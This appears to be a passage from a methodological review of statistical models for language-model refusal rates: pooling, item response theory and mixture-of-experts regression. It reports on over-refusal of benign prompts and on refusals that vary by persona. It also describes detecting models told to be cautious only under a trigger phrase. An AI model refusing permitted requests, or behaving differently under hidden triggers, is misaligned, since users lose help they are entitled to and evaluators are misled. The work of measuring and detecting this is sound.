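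Groups overlap, and an evaluator who cares about a combination has to measure it directly, because its refusal rate does not follow in any simple way from the rates for its parts. Khorramrouz and Levy tested 24 combinations, such as Mexican men, with 400 templates each. When they combined two groups with high refusal rates, the combined rate usually fell between the two separate rates. When they combined a transgender identity with a nationality or religion that had a lower refusal rate, the combined rate was often well above the rate for the nationality or religion alone, and in GPT-4o it sometimes exceeded the rate for transgender people as well.

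The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, more than the 1,000 prompts in the running example. Even 20 prompts per cell would require 20,480 prompts and leave wide margins of error, a problem that partial pooling addresses. If none of the cells truly differed from the rest, testing each at the 5% level would produce about 51 false alarms.

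When results are reported only for groups named in advance, collecting more data does not reveal a group that nobody named. In the running example, the evaluator usefully records whether a prompt mentions a weapon or a drug. The refusal rate is 3.45% without such a mention (95% interval about 2.7% to 4.3%) and 19.4% with one (about 15.3% to 23.5%), with both intervals allowing for repeated answers. The difference is real, and a developer could act on it. But the refusal rate in the hidden high-refusal group is 60%, and a larger sample would only narrow the second interval around 19.4%.

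A defender of named groups can reply that the evaluator should choose better names. *XSTest* does this by sorting its safe prompts by what might trigger a refusal. One of its ten types has 25 prompts containing homonyms, words with both a violent and an innocent meaning, such as "kill" in the question about a Python process. This is probably the best answer, and it works well for triggers that people have already noticed. But the groups are small, so if a model refused 3 of the 25 prompts, the interval for its refusal rate would run from 4% to 30%.

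Developers using this approach also get no warning when the list is incomplete. In the running example, 800 prompts look nearly trouble-free under the named split. Of the 138 refusals expected among them, 60 come from the 20 high-refusal prompts that mention neither a weapon nor a drug. Repairing every weapon-or-drug prompt would remove none of these 60.

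## The case for graded variation and partial pooling

A third view of refusal data is that most differences between prompts, and between users, are differences of degree. A question about hunting knives sounds a little more alarming than one about kitchen knives, and a question about throwing knives sounds a little more alarming still, with no natural place to draw a line. On this view, a continuous distribution of refusal rates describes the differences better than a few types do. An evaluator who accepts this can also estimate many small groups together, including combinations of attributes with almost no data.

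### The multilevel logistic model

The usual mathematical form of this view is a multilevel logistic model, also known as a hierarchical or mixed model. For a response to prompt i in group g, such as a language or a topic:

logit P(refusal) = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + v_g

uᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²_prompt)

v_g ~ Normal(0, σ²_group)

Here β₀ is a common intercept, β₁ is the effect of the covariate x, uᵢ is the prompt's own departure from what x predicts, and v_g is a departure that all prompts in the group share. The symbol ~ means "is a random draw from".

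The terms add up on the logit scale. Suppose the intercept is −3, which corresponds to a refusal rate of 4.7%. Mentioning a weapon adds 1.5 and raises the rate to 18%. If the prompt's wording adds another 1 and its language adds another 0.5, the logit reaches 0 and the rate rises to 50%.

The variances σ²_prompt and σ²_group, called variance components, measure how much prompts and groups vary. If σ_group is close to zero, the groups hardly differ after adjusting for x. If σ_prompt is 1, a prompt one standard deviation above the average has 2.7 times the average prompt's odds of refusal.

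The normal distribution applies to the logits, so the refusal rates can be very skewed. In the running example without x, a normal distribution with mean −5.2 and standard deviation 2.9 reproduces both the average refusal rate and the variance between prompts. The median prompt has a refusal rate of about 0.6%, although the average is 6.6%. Converting the intercept back into a percentage gives the rate for the median prompt, which can be far from the overall rate.

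The meaning of a coefficient also depends on whether the model includes prompt effects. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a model with prompt effects to compare answers to the same prompts across modalities and search settings, and reports odds ratios that describe how a change of setting affects the answers to a given prompt. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, chose a logistic regression without prompt effects, which estimates the average effect over all prompts. They had only 20 prompts, too few to estimate the variance between prompts precisely.

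### Partial pooling

An evaluator with many small groups could use each group's raw rate or give every group the overall rate. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each group's estimate from its raw rate toward the overall rate, by an amount the data determine.

The arithmetic is simplest with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for rates between 0 and 1. One can describe it by its mean m and a weight w, which counts like w earlier responses. If a group then has r refusals in n responses, the estimate is

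(w × m + r) / (w + n)

Take a mean of 6.6% and a weight of 50. A group with 3 refusals in 20 responses has a raw rate of 15%, and its pooled estimate is (3.3 + 3) / 70 = 9%. More data would let the group keep more of its own rate:

| Refusals | Raw rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 4.7% |
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 9.0% |
| 30 of 200 | 15% | 13.3% |
| 300 of 2,000 | 15% | 14.8% |

Pooling also narrows the interval. For 3 refusals in 20 independent responses, the Wilson interval runs from 5% to 36%, and the pooled interval from about 3.5% to 17%. The Beta-binomial model combines a Beta distribution for the rates with a binomial distribution for the counts.

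Using a weight of 50 means assuming that true group rates have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The same group's estimate would be 12.2% with a weight of 10, which allows for larger differences, and 7.4% with a weight of 200. An evaluator with dozens of groups can estimate the weight from how much the groups differ, but with three or four groups it is mostly an assumption. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, propose reporting the range of results over a set of plausible priors, which seems wise when there are few groups.

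How much pooling helps in practice depends on what the estimates move towards. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use a normal version of the same rule, in which a group's own data receive the weight

σ² / (σ² + d)

where σ² is the variance of true group means around the value that the model predicts, and d is the sampling variance of the group's own estimate. They tested the method on data with every outcome known, so they could compare the estimates with the truth. One test used 34 types of task and about 27 graded questions per type. Pooling towards a common mean barely improved on the raw rates. The typical error fell from 8.2 to 5.9 percentage points only after they added a covariate, the share of earlier models that had solved each question, and allowed related tasks to share information.

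In their other test, users rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, and the researchers estimated mean satisfaction in 63 groups. In one sample, the 95% intervals for the quarter of groups with the least data averaged 15 points wide without smoothing and 7 points wide with smoothing and good covariates. These groups were also the least satisfied, so smoothing added precision where a monitor would want it. But Kawano and colleagues warn that a wrong model does the most damage to estimates for small groups, because those estimates borrow the most information from other groups.

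This suggests pulling a small language's refusal rate towards the rate for languages with similar amounts of training text. The mean of all languages would probably be a poor target.

### HiBayES and NIST AI 800-3

Government institutes on both sides of the Atlantic have promoted multilevel models for AI evaluation, so far mainly for capabilities. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a framework and software for fitting these models by Bayesian methods, which combine a prior distribution with the data. The paper recommends the framework especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

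Their first demonstration has far more data than that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Averaging all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. HiBayES places overall performance midway between the two domains, and Luettgau and colleagues regard 78% as an overestimate. But the choice between these figures depends on how much weight each domain should get, and an evaluator whose users mostly ask reasoning questions should prefer 78%.

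The demonstration uses a prior under which domains typically differ by about 0.1 on the logit scale, but the actual gap between coding and reasoning is 1.8. A small group has too little data to outweigh such a prior, though thousands of answers can. If σ really were 0.1, the data from a group with 3 refusals in 20 would contribute less than 3% of that group's estimate. The prior is, if anything, too informative, although Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticise HiBayES for relying on non-informative priors. Luettgau and colleagues advise simulating data from the prior before fitting, which would expose the problem.

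Their rule for declaring two models equivalent also works poorly for small groups. It treats performance as the same when one interval lies entirely inside the other. A group with very few responses has a wide interval, so the rule could count it as equivalent to almost any other group.

The demonstration most relevant to refusals uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks the agents either always succeeded or always failed. A Beta-binomial model predicted these data better than a binomial one, because a Beta distribution can put most of its probability near 0 and 1. So a continuous distribution doesn't require most prompts to be near the middle. The binomial model also let tasks differ, through normally distributed effects, but its prior favoured modest differences, which may explain some of its poor fit.

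A single Beta distribution is sometimes enough. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) allowed mixtures of up to four Beta distributions, but a single one did best on a standard selection score in every fit to 3,600 science questions with five answers each. Researchers have also used a Beta distribution of per-prompt failure rates to predict the risk of failure when prompts are repeated.

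The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. This guidance distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those.

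The same distinction applies to refusal rates. In the running example both estimates are 6.64%, but the intervals differ:

- For the 1,000 prompts in the benchmark, only chance between repeated answers matters. The standard error is 0.27 points, and the interval runs from 6.1% to 7.2%.
- For all similar prompts, the choice of prompts matters too, and the interval is Miller's clustered one, 5.5% to 7.8%.

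Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without giving good evidence that they would differ on other prompts of the same kind.

Keller and colleagues tested multilevel models on simulated data and on 22 commercial language models across three benchmarks. When the multilevel model was well specified, its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check.

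Multilevel models can also reveal differences in variation between tasks with the same average score. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models scored roughly 83% on average. On word problems about simple tables, the models were more consistent on each question, but their performance varied more between questions. The pattern was reversed when they judged whether arguments were valid. In refusal data, the first pattern would give a developer reason to examine particular prompts, while the second would suggest that refusals were unpredictable in general.

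### Item response theory

The same ideas have a long history in educational testing, where item response theory models students of varying ability answering questions of varying difficulty. For safety benchmarks, language models take the place of students and prompts take the place of questions. The common two-parameter version is

logit P(safe response) = a(θ − b)

where θ is the language model's position on a continuous scale, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models on either side of b. If a is 1 for every prompt, this is a multilevel logistic model with one effect for the language model and one for the prompt.

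The largest application to safety so far is by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected responses from 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. After estimating each model's position on each benchmark, they used factor analysis, which looks for a smaller number of scales that could explain the correlations. For this step they had complete scores for 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three as follows:

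- Refusal strictness covers three benchmarks of harmful requests and, in the opposite direction, one of benign requests that look harmful.
- Truthfulness covers a test of common misconceptions and another set of harmful questions. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01).
- Contextual harm covers a set of direct harmful requests and a set of health questions. Its correlation with refusal strictness is 0.65.

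The first factor appears to conflict with Al Hasan and Biswas, who found almost no relation between over-refusal and harmful compliance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more benign ones, with correlations between −0.77 and −0.67 between models' positions on two harmful-request benchmarks and their positions on the benign one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide better evidence about models in general because they tested 134 models, while Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21, though the choice of benchmarks may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, a correlation of −0.7 leaves about half the variance unexplained.

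The evidence for the third factor, contextual harm, is weaker. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot clearly decide between two and three factors, and one of their standard tests favoured two. The two benchmarks behind contextual harm are also the only ones of the eight that score responses by matching strings of text, so the factor could reflect the scoring method as much as the models' behaviour.

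A single scale can be too simple even within one benchmark. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 81 models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, by hiding a fifth of the responses and predicting them. The prediction error, measured by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, was 0.470 with one scale and 0.258 with three, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. Adding one parameter per prompt to the single-scale model reduced the error to 0.322, about 70% of that improvement. Much of the simplest model's extra error therefore came from the shape of its curve, and a smaller part from having only one scale.

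Continuous scales can also separate models that have similar percentage scores. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 95% on one set of human-written adversarial dialogues, yet their estimated positions on the continuous scale ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Large differences are hard to see in percentages near 100%. On 1,000 prompts, a score of 95.7% means 43 unsafe answers, while 99.9% means one.

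### A small, extreme group

Critics object that a single bell curve smooths away a small group with very different behaviour. This happens in the running example, where the true rates are 2% and 60%. The normal curve fitted earlier puts about 12% of prompts at rates between 10% and 50%, when no prompts fall in that range, and only 4% at rates above 50%, when the true share is 8%.

Partial pooling can similarly distort the estimate for a named group. With the Beta distribution used above, a group with 12 refusals in 20 has a pooled estimate of 22%, even if its true rate is 60%.

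Defenders reply that the evaluator should check the residuals, the differences between the data and what the model predicts. Under that Beta distribution, 12 or more refusals in 20 would occur in fewer than two groups in a million, so the group would stand out. The check is much weaker with less data. Three or more refusals in five would occur by chance in about one group in 210, so an evaluator with several hundred groups should expect to see it.

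For hidden groups there is no label to check, but the evaluator can still count how many prompts drew each number of refusals:

| Refusals in five answers | Expected prompts, true two groups | Expected prompts, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 832 | 831 |
| 1 | 91 | 89 |
| 2 | 22 | 34 |
| 3 | 28 | 20 |
| 4 | 21 | 14 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 |

The bell curve predicts a steady decline, but the true groups produce a bump at three and four. A standard goodness-of-fit test would usually detect the difference with 1,000 prompts and usually miss it with 200.

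Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide some evidence that residuals work on real models. They told models to be as cautious as possible, either on every prompt, only in one category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They then looked for answers that were improbable given each model's estimated position on the scale. At a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models, this method caught 90% of the runs with caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs with caution everywhere, since a uniformly cautious model resembles an ordinary model at another point on the scale. Residuals are therefore good at revealing behaviour confined to some prompts, which is what a hidden group would produce.

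An evaluator can also replace the normal distribution with one that has heavier tails, such as Student's t. This gives extreme values more probability, so the model pulls the estimate for an unusual prompt or group less strongly toward the average. The distribution still has a single peak on the logit scale, so it would not reproduce the bump in the table. A model with separate groups would, although a few groups can be only a rough approximation to a continuum.

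Small evaluations often cannot settle whether behaviour varies by degree or falls into distinct subgroups. In Burnat and Davidson's pilot, the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct gave 48 harmful answers in 840 attempts, and 29 of them came from one prompt. The model gave harmful answers in 69% of its 42 attempts at that prompt, compared with 2.4% for the other 19 prompts together. The prompt still stands out after averaging over attempts, but finding one such prompt among 20 is compatible with a true share of such prompts anywhere from about 1% to 24%.

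## The case for hidden groups that depend on covariates

An evaluator who suspects that some prompts behave quite unlike the rest, as one of OLMo's 20 prompts did, can use a statistical model with a small number of hidden groups instead of a single curve of refusal rates. Mixture-of-experts regression allows covariates both to help predict which group a prompt belongs to and to change the refusal rate within a group.

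### The gate and the experts

Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter write the general model as

p(y | x) = sum over g of η_g(x) × f_g(y | θ_g(x))

Here y is the outcome for one prompt, x is its covariates, and g indexes the G hidden groups. The gate, η_g(x), is the probability that a prompt with covariates x belongs to group g, and these probabilities sum to 1. The expert, f_g, is the distribution of outcomes within group g, and θ_g(x) holds its parameters. For any fixed x, the formula is a weighted average of G distributions, so the model is also called a "conditional mixture model". *Gaussian Parsimonious Clustering Models with Covariates and a Noise Component* (2017) mentions this name.

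The usual gate is a multinomial logit, which extends the logit from two groups to any number. One group serves as the baseline, and every other group has its own line:

log [η_g(x) / η₁(x)] = γ_g0 + γ_g1 x

With two groups there is only one such line. In the running example it is −3.66 + 2.82x, which relates mentioning a weapon or drug to belonging to the high-refusal group. A third group, say of prompts that the language model always refuses, would require a second line with its own two coefficients.

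For refusals, a natural expert is a logistic regression:

logit π_g(x) = β_g0 + β_g1 x

where π_g(x) is the refusal rate in group g. The number of refusals in five answers then follows a binomial distribution with that rate. In the running example the intercepts are −3.89 for the low-refusal group (2%) and 0.41 for the high-refusal group (60%). Both slopes are zero, because x has no effect within a group.

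The outcome y has to cover all five answers to a prompt, since each prompt stays in one group across all attempts. If an analyst treated every answer as a separate case with its own group, every prompt with x = 1 would have the same refusal rate of 19.4% on each attempt. The model would then predict that the language model answers all five attempts for only 34% of such prompts, compared with 64% when each prompt stays in one of two groups.

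The gate gives a prompt's membership probability before anyone has seen the answers. Bayes' rule updates it afterwards:

P(group g | x, y) = η_g(x) f_g(y) / sum over all groups of the same product

When the language model refuses a prompt once in five attempts, the probability that the prompt belongs to the high-refusal group is 2% if it mentions no weapon or drug and 26% if it does. When the model refuses twice in five attempts, the probabilities are 61% and 96%. So the covariate matters most when the answers alone leave the prompt's group unclear.

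### Where the covariates enter

An analyst can include covariates in the gate, the experts, both or neither. The four models have different interpretations when applied to refusals. The last column gives the number of parameters for two groups and one covariate.

| Covariates enter | Usual name | Meaning for refusals | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Mixture model | There are kinds of prompt with different refusal rates, and the model makes no use of recorded features | 3 |
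| Experts only | Mixture of regressions | A feature changes the refusal rate within a kind but does not predict the kind | 5 |
| Gate only | Simple mixture of experts | A feature predicts the kind but has no effect within it | 4 |
| Gate and experts | Standard mixture-of-experts regression | A feature can do both | 6 |

Names vary between fields. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) calls a model "gating-network" if covariates enter only the gate and "expert-network" if they enter only the experts. *Extending Mixture of Experts Model to Investigate Heterogeneity of Trajectories* (2020) uses "within-class heterogeneity" for the differences among members of the same group that covariates in the experts account for.

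The gate and the experts can use different covariates, as they do in *Robust mixture of experts modeling using the t distribution* (2017). This could suit refusal data well. For instance, the topic of a prompt might predict its group, while the system prompt might shift the refusal rate within every group.

Two of these models can give the same value for every rate an evaluator would normally report, so it is easy to underestimate how much the choice between them matters. The table below compares the running example, a gate-only model, with an invented experts-only model.

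| | Gate only | Experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Share in high-refusal group, x = 0 | 2.5% | 8% |
| Share in high-refusal group, x = 1 | 30% | 8% |
| Rate in low-refusal group, x = 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Rate in low-refusal group, x = 1 | 2% | 13.3% |
| Rate in high-refusal group, x = 0 | 60% | 20% |
| Rate in high-refusal group, x = 1 | 60% | 90% |
| Overall rate, x = 0 | 3.45% | 3.45% |
| Overall rate, x = 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
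| Prompts with x = 1 and no refusals in five answers | 127 of 200 | 90 of 200 |

In the gate-only model, most questions about weapons and drugs are not at risk of refusal, and a developer should look for what distinguishes the other 30%. In the experts-only model, refusals are more common for every kind of prompt that mentions a weapon or drug, so the problem is with the topic in general. The named groups' rates are consistent with both models, but a developer can use repeated answers to tell the models apart, as the last row shows.

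A multilevel model of the kind Luettgau and colleagues recommend is closer to the second account, because x shifts every prompt's logit by the same amount.

Including covariates adds many parameters and many possible models. With three groups and ten covariates, a mixture model without covariates has 5 parameters and the full regression has 55. Each covariate can be included in the gate, the experts, both, or neither, which gives 2²⁰ possible models, just over a million, for each number of groups. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter note that analysts therefore rarely search them all.

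### From switching regressions to experts

Economists had an early version of the model. In *A New Approach to Estimating Switching Regressions* (1972), Richard Quandt considered data that come from two regression equations, with no record of which equation produced which observation. He assumed that each observation comes from the first equation with probability λ and from the second with probability 1 − λ, and estimated λ along with everything else. In present terms, this is an experts-only model with two groups.

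Goldfeld and Quandt soon described a gate in *The Estimation of Structural Shifts by Switching Regressions* (1973), where they call letting λ depend on an observed variable a straightforward generalisation. They also discuss models in which the analyst knows the dividing line. Hamermesh, for example, had fitted one wage equation for years with inflation of up to 2% and another for years above it, much as an evaluator might separate prompts by topic. Goldfeld and Quandt contrast models that have a small number of regimes with random-coefficient models, whose coefficients can take infinitely many values. Econometricians therefore already had counterparts to named groups, hidden groups and graded variation in 1973.

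Researchers separately added a gate to latent-class analysis, a method for sorting people into types by their answers to several questions. In Dayton and Macready's 1988 model, covariates, called "concomitant variables", predict which class a person belongs to. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter include this model in the mixture-of-experts family.

The terms "expert" and "gating network" come from machine learning. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) describes a way to train neural networks on tasks made up of different subtasks. A single network learns such tasks slowly, because adjusting it for one subtask disturbs what it has learned about another. The system instead has several small networks, called experts, and a gating network that learns which expert should handle each case.

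Earlier systems blended the experts' outputs, so each expert learned to correct the errors the others left. Jacobs and colleagues instead had the gate pick a single expert at random, with probabilities that depend on the input, so each expert had to produce the whole answer itself. This change matters for interpreting the groups, because an expert that only corrects other experts' errors does not describe any group of cases.

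Jacobs and colleagues tested the system on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers. The vowels form two easily confused pairs, and different experts came to specialise in different pairs, although the training data did not label the pairs. The researchers report that the system matched ordinary networks' 90% accuracy on new speakers after about half as many passes through the training data.

The vowel results also show that counting active experts can overstate the number of groups. Whether the system started with four experts or eight, only two or three remained in use. In one run, two of the three active experts handled the same pair of vowels. The best boundary between those vowels is slightly curved, but each expert could draw only a straight line, so the system used two lines to approximate the curve. An analyst who assumed that each active expert handled a different kind of vowel problem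 would have counted three kinds instead of two. Groups of prompts could be overcounted in the same way if refusal rates vary in a pattern too complex for a single expert to fit.

Jordan and Jacobs (1994), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, recast the system as a form of regression by making both the gate and the experts generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. For yes-or-no outcomes, the experts are logistic regressions. They also arranged the gates in a tree, so that the first gate could divide prompts broadly and later gates could subdivide each part.

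The tree resembles a decision tree with soft splits. Each gate gives a case a probability of being on either side of a boundary, rather than putting it on one side, so cases near the boundary help to estimate both experts. Jordan and Jacobs point out that the size of the gate's coefficients controls how sharp the split is. If the slopes are zero, the covariates don't predict membership. If the slopes are very large, the covariates practically determine membership, and the hidden groups become groups that an evaluator could have named. The running example lies between these extremes.

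Many current language models contain layers also called "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks to save computation. In the regression, the experts are outcome probabilities that an analyst fits to a table of labelled responses. The regression can be used whether or not the language model under test has such layers.

### A gate that matches a simple table

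The simplest example from Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter is the simulated one mentioned earlier, in which men had about 16 times the odds of belonging to the second cluster. Each observation consists of two measurements. Fitting the mixture without covariates and then counting men and women in each cluster gives this table:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 75 | 17 |
| Cluster 2 | 23 | 85 |

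Adding gender to the gate contributed almost nothing in this example. Every observation stayed in the same cluster. The coefficient for gender had a standard error of 0.36, which gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 33 for the odds ratio. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter present this as an advantage over the table, which doesn't quantify the relation by itself. But the odds ratio can be calculated from the table's four counts, (75 × 85) / (17 × 23) = 16.3, and the usual formula for the standard error of its logarithm also gives 0.36.

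Estimating the gate and the experts together adds more when the groups overlap. Suppose the evaluator in the running example fits two groups without covariates, assigns each prompt to its more probable group, and then compares prompts with and without a weapon or drug. On average, the odds ratio is about 14 instead of the true 16.7, because a few wrongly assigned prompts weaken the relation. If the two refusal rates were 5% and 30% instead of 2% and 60%, the same procedure would give an odds ratio of only 5.3. Joint estimation accounts for the uncertain memberships and avoids this bias, at least in large samples.

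### Two patterns and no predictor

A second example uses real data on 237 American teenagers, who were 13 in 1976 and reported their marijuana use in five annual surveys. Each report fell into one of three categories: never, at most once a month, or more often. The outcome for each teenager was the whole series of reports, just as the outcome for a prompt is its whole set of answers. Each expert was a table of probabilities for moving from one category to another between surveys.

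The best-fitting model had two groups, with 56% and 44% of the teenagers. In the larger group, those who had never used marijuana had about a 90% chance each year of remaining non-users. In the smaller group, the chance was 70% to 76% in each of the first three years and 45% in the last. These yearly figures multiply to a 69% chance that a 13-year-old non-user in the larger group would still be one at 17, and an 18% chance in the smaller group.

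Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter then added two covariates to the gate, gender and whether the teenager had already used marijuana in 1976. Neither clearly predicted membership. The coefficient for boys was 0.28, with an interval from −0.71 to 1.22, and the model without the two covariates fitted better, by a factor of about seven on a Bayesian measure. They conclude that boys and girls have about the same risk of belonging to the second group, and that the factors that matter are unobserved.

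This goes a little too far. The interval for boys' odds runs from half to 3.4 times those of girls, so the data do not rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. Still, the example shows that the method can find groups without finding anything that predicts them. An evaluator could well get the same result with refusals, which would be useful to know because it would suggest that none of the recorded covariates captures what triggers the refusals.

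### Groups that change their meaning

The third example uses records of who asked whom for professional advice over the previous year among 71 lawyers in an American corporate law firm. The model places the lawyers in an abstract space, where those closer together are more likely to ask each other for advice, and sorts them into two clusters. Covariates such as office, seniority and type of practice can predict which cluster a lawyer belongs to, or they can directly affect the probability that one lawyer asks another for advice, which corresponds to including covariates in the experts.

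When covariates do not affect the links directly, the clusters have to account for most of the network's structure, including the tendency to consult people in the same office or practice. When covariates do affect the links, the clusters describe only the structure that office, practice and the other covariates leave unexplained. The groups therefore mean different things in the two models, and the gate's coefficients differ too. Litigators' odds of belonging to the second cluster were about 24 times those of corporate lawyers when covariates entered only the gate, and 8.5 times when they also affected the links. These estimates are rough, because the standard deviations of the coefficients are around 1.

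The model with covariates in both the gate and the experts had the best score for fit. But Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter warn against choosing a variant automatically, because the right one depends on what the analyst wants the clusters to represent. That seems correct, and the choice for refusals is similar. The hidden groups may largely reproduce the topics if an evaluator leaves topic out of the experts. If topic is included there, the groups will consist of prompts refused more or less often than is normal for their topic. An evaluator looking for an unknown trigger would probably prefer to include topic in the experts, while one who wants to know which topics are risky needs it in the gate.

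Even the number of groups can depend on where the covariates enter the model. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter also analysed a poll of 1,083 Irish voters, who ranked the five candidates in the 1997 presidential election. They used BIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises parameters, to choose the best version of each variant.

| Covariates enter | BIC (lower is better) | Groups of voters |
|---|---|---|
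| Gate only | 8491 | 4 |
| Gate and experts | 8512 | 3 |
| Nowhere | 8513 | 3 |
| Experts only | 8528 | 1 |

Age and satisfaction with the government predicted a voter's group in the best model. Older voters were much less likely to belong to a liberal group than to a conservative one. But some of the other relationships are less certain than the paper's discussion implies. Compared with voters who had no opinion, voters who were satisfied with the government had an estimated 3.12 times the odds of belonging to the third group rather than the first, but the interval runs from 0.94 to 10.31. Even with a thousand respondents, the gate may be poorly estimated when it has to separate four groups.

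The running example is easier because it has 1,000 prompts and only two groups. If the evaluator knew every prompt's group, the interval for the odds ratio of 16.7 would run from about 10 to 29. The actual interval is somewhat wider because the evaluator has to infer the groups from five answers per prompt.

### Finding a group that nobody named

The main argument for mixture-of-experts regression is that it can find a group no one defined in advance and then show which covariates predict membership. It infers groups from the pattern of responses, so a group can include prompts that share no recorded feature. In the running example, a successful fit would estimate the size and refusal rate of the high-refusal group, and how strongly a mention of a weapon or drug predicts membership.

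Nobody appears to have published a mixture-of-experts regression of refusal data, so this argument rests on results from other fields and on examples where the groups exist by construction.

The evaluator may not need a model to list the high-refusal prompts. Picking out every prompt with two or more refusals in five answers would catch about 73 of the 80 high-refusal prompts and wrongly include three or four of the other 920. It would be hard to make a better list. This rule works less well when the groups' refusal rates are closer together, and it can show how common the high-refusal group is among prompts with a given feature only through the diluted comparison described above.

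The gate also does not always predict better than named groups. For a prompt that nobody has tried, the fitted model in the running example would predict exactly the named groups' refusal rates. Its predictions improve on those rates once the first answer is known. If the language model refuses a new prompt that mentions neither, the probability that the prompt is in the high-refusal group rises from 2.5% to 43%, and the chance that a second attempt is also refused is 27%. An evaluator who knew only the named group's rate would expect 3.45%. The difference is considerable for a user deciding whether to try again or a developer deciding which complaints to investigate.

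The gate can use only covariates that someone has recorded. In the running example it would direct the developer to prompts about weapons and drugs, which contain 60 of the 80 high-refusal prompts, but it would not show what the other 20 have in common. The membership probabilities would still help the developer find most of those 20. About 21 of the 800 prompts without a weapon or drug would draw two or more refusals, and about 18 of those would belong to the high-refusal group. A person could read 21 prompts in a few minutes, notice that several use a word like "kill" in a harmless sense, record that as a new covariate and fit the model again.

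## Fitting the model to refusal data, step by step

As of December 2026, the published studies closest to a mixture-of-experts regression of refusals or harmful outputs each use either covariates or hidden groups, but not both.

Researchers usually fit an ordinary logistic regression to find out what predicts refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports one with four predictors: the persona, the task, the phrasing and the language model. A Black persona has a coefficient of 2.62, which multiplies the odds of refusal by about 14. Each persona has a single coefficient for all tasks, so the regression cannot show whether a persona raises refusals a little on every prompt or a lot on a few. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) reports three regressions for each model, one each for persona, social group and prompt template.

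The closest use of hidden groups is in *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023), which studies chatbots that learn from users' safety labels when some users are trolls. Ilagan gave each of 200 real utterances to 5 of 50 simulated users and sorted the utterances into two groups using only the pattern of labels. This worked well even when 90% of the users were trolls, as long as the trolls consistently gave the wrong label. The labels could not show which group was safe, so Ilagan assumed the larger one was. The model has no covariates, and the labels describe utterances rather than a language model's refusals.

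*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models an outcome closer to the right one, each prompt's harmful-output rate. It uses a Beta distribution for this rate and optionally adds a group of prompts that never produce harmful output, but it doesn't use covariates to predict which prompts belong to that group.

Other researchers sort prompts by a fixed threshold. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes an experiment with 25 outputs for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least 80% of its outputs were clear refusals or at least 80% were clear compliance. This suited their aim of contrasting refusal and compliance inside the model, but it discarded the prompts in between. A mixture model would keep those prompts and give them partial membership in each group.

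### What to group

An evaluator first has to decide whether to group prompts, personas or users. The same table of responses can contain clear groups of one kind and none of another. Suppose 20 personas each put the same 100 prompts to a model, and the overall refusal rate is 10%.

- If the model refuses the same 10 prompts whoever asks, there are two groups of prompts, but every persona has a refusal rate of 10%.
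- If the model refuses everything from two personas and nothing from the other 18, there are two groups of personas, but every prompt has a refusal rate of 10%.

In the second case, an evaluator who grouped prompts would miss a serious problem. If only certain combinations of persona and prompt trigger refusals, the evaluator has to group the pairs and collect several answers to each. With five answers per pair, this example would need 10,000 responses.

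Real users choose their own prompts, so a group of often-refused users may just be people who ask about riskier topics. Including the topic as a predictor in the experts removes some of this confounding. *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025) groups people who use language models into four classes of learners based on their devices, settings and tasks. These classes don't measure how the models treat them.

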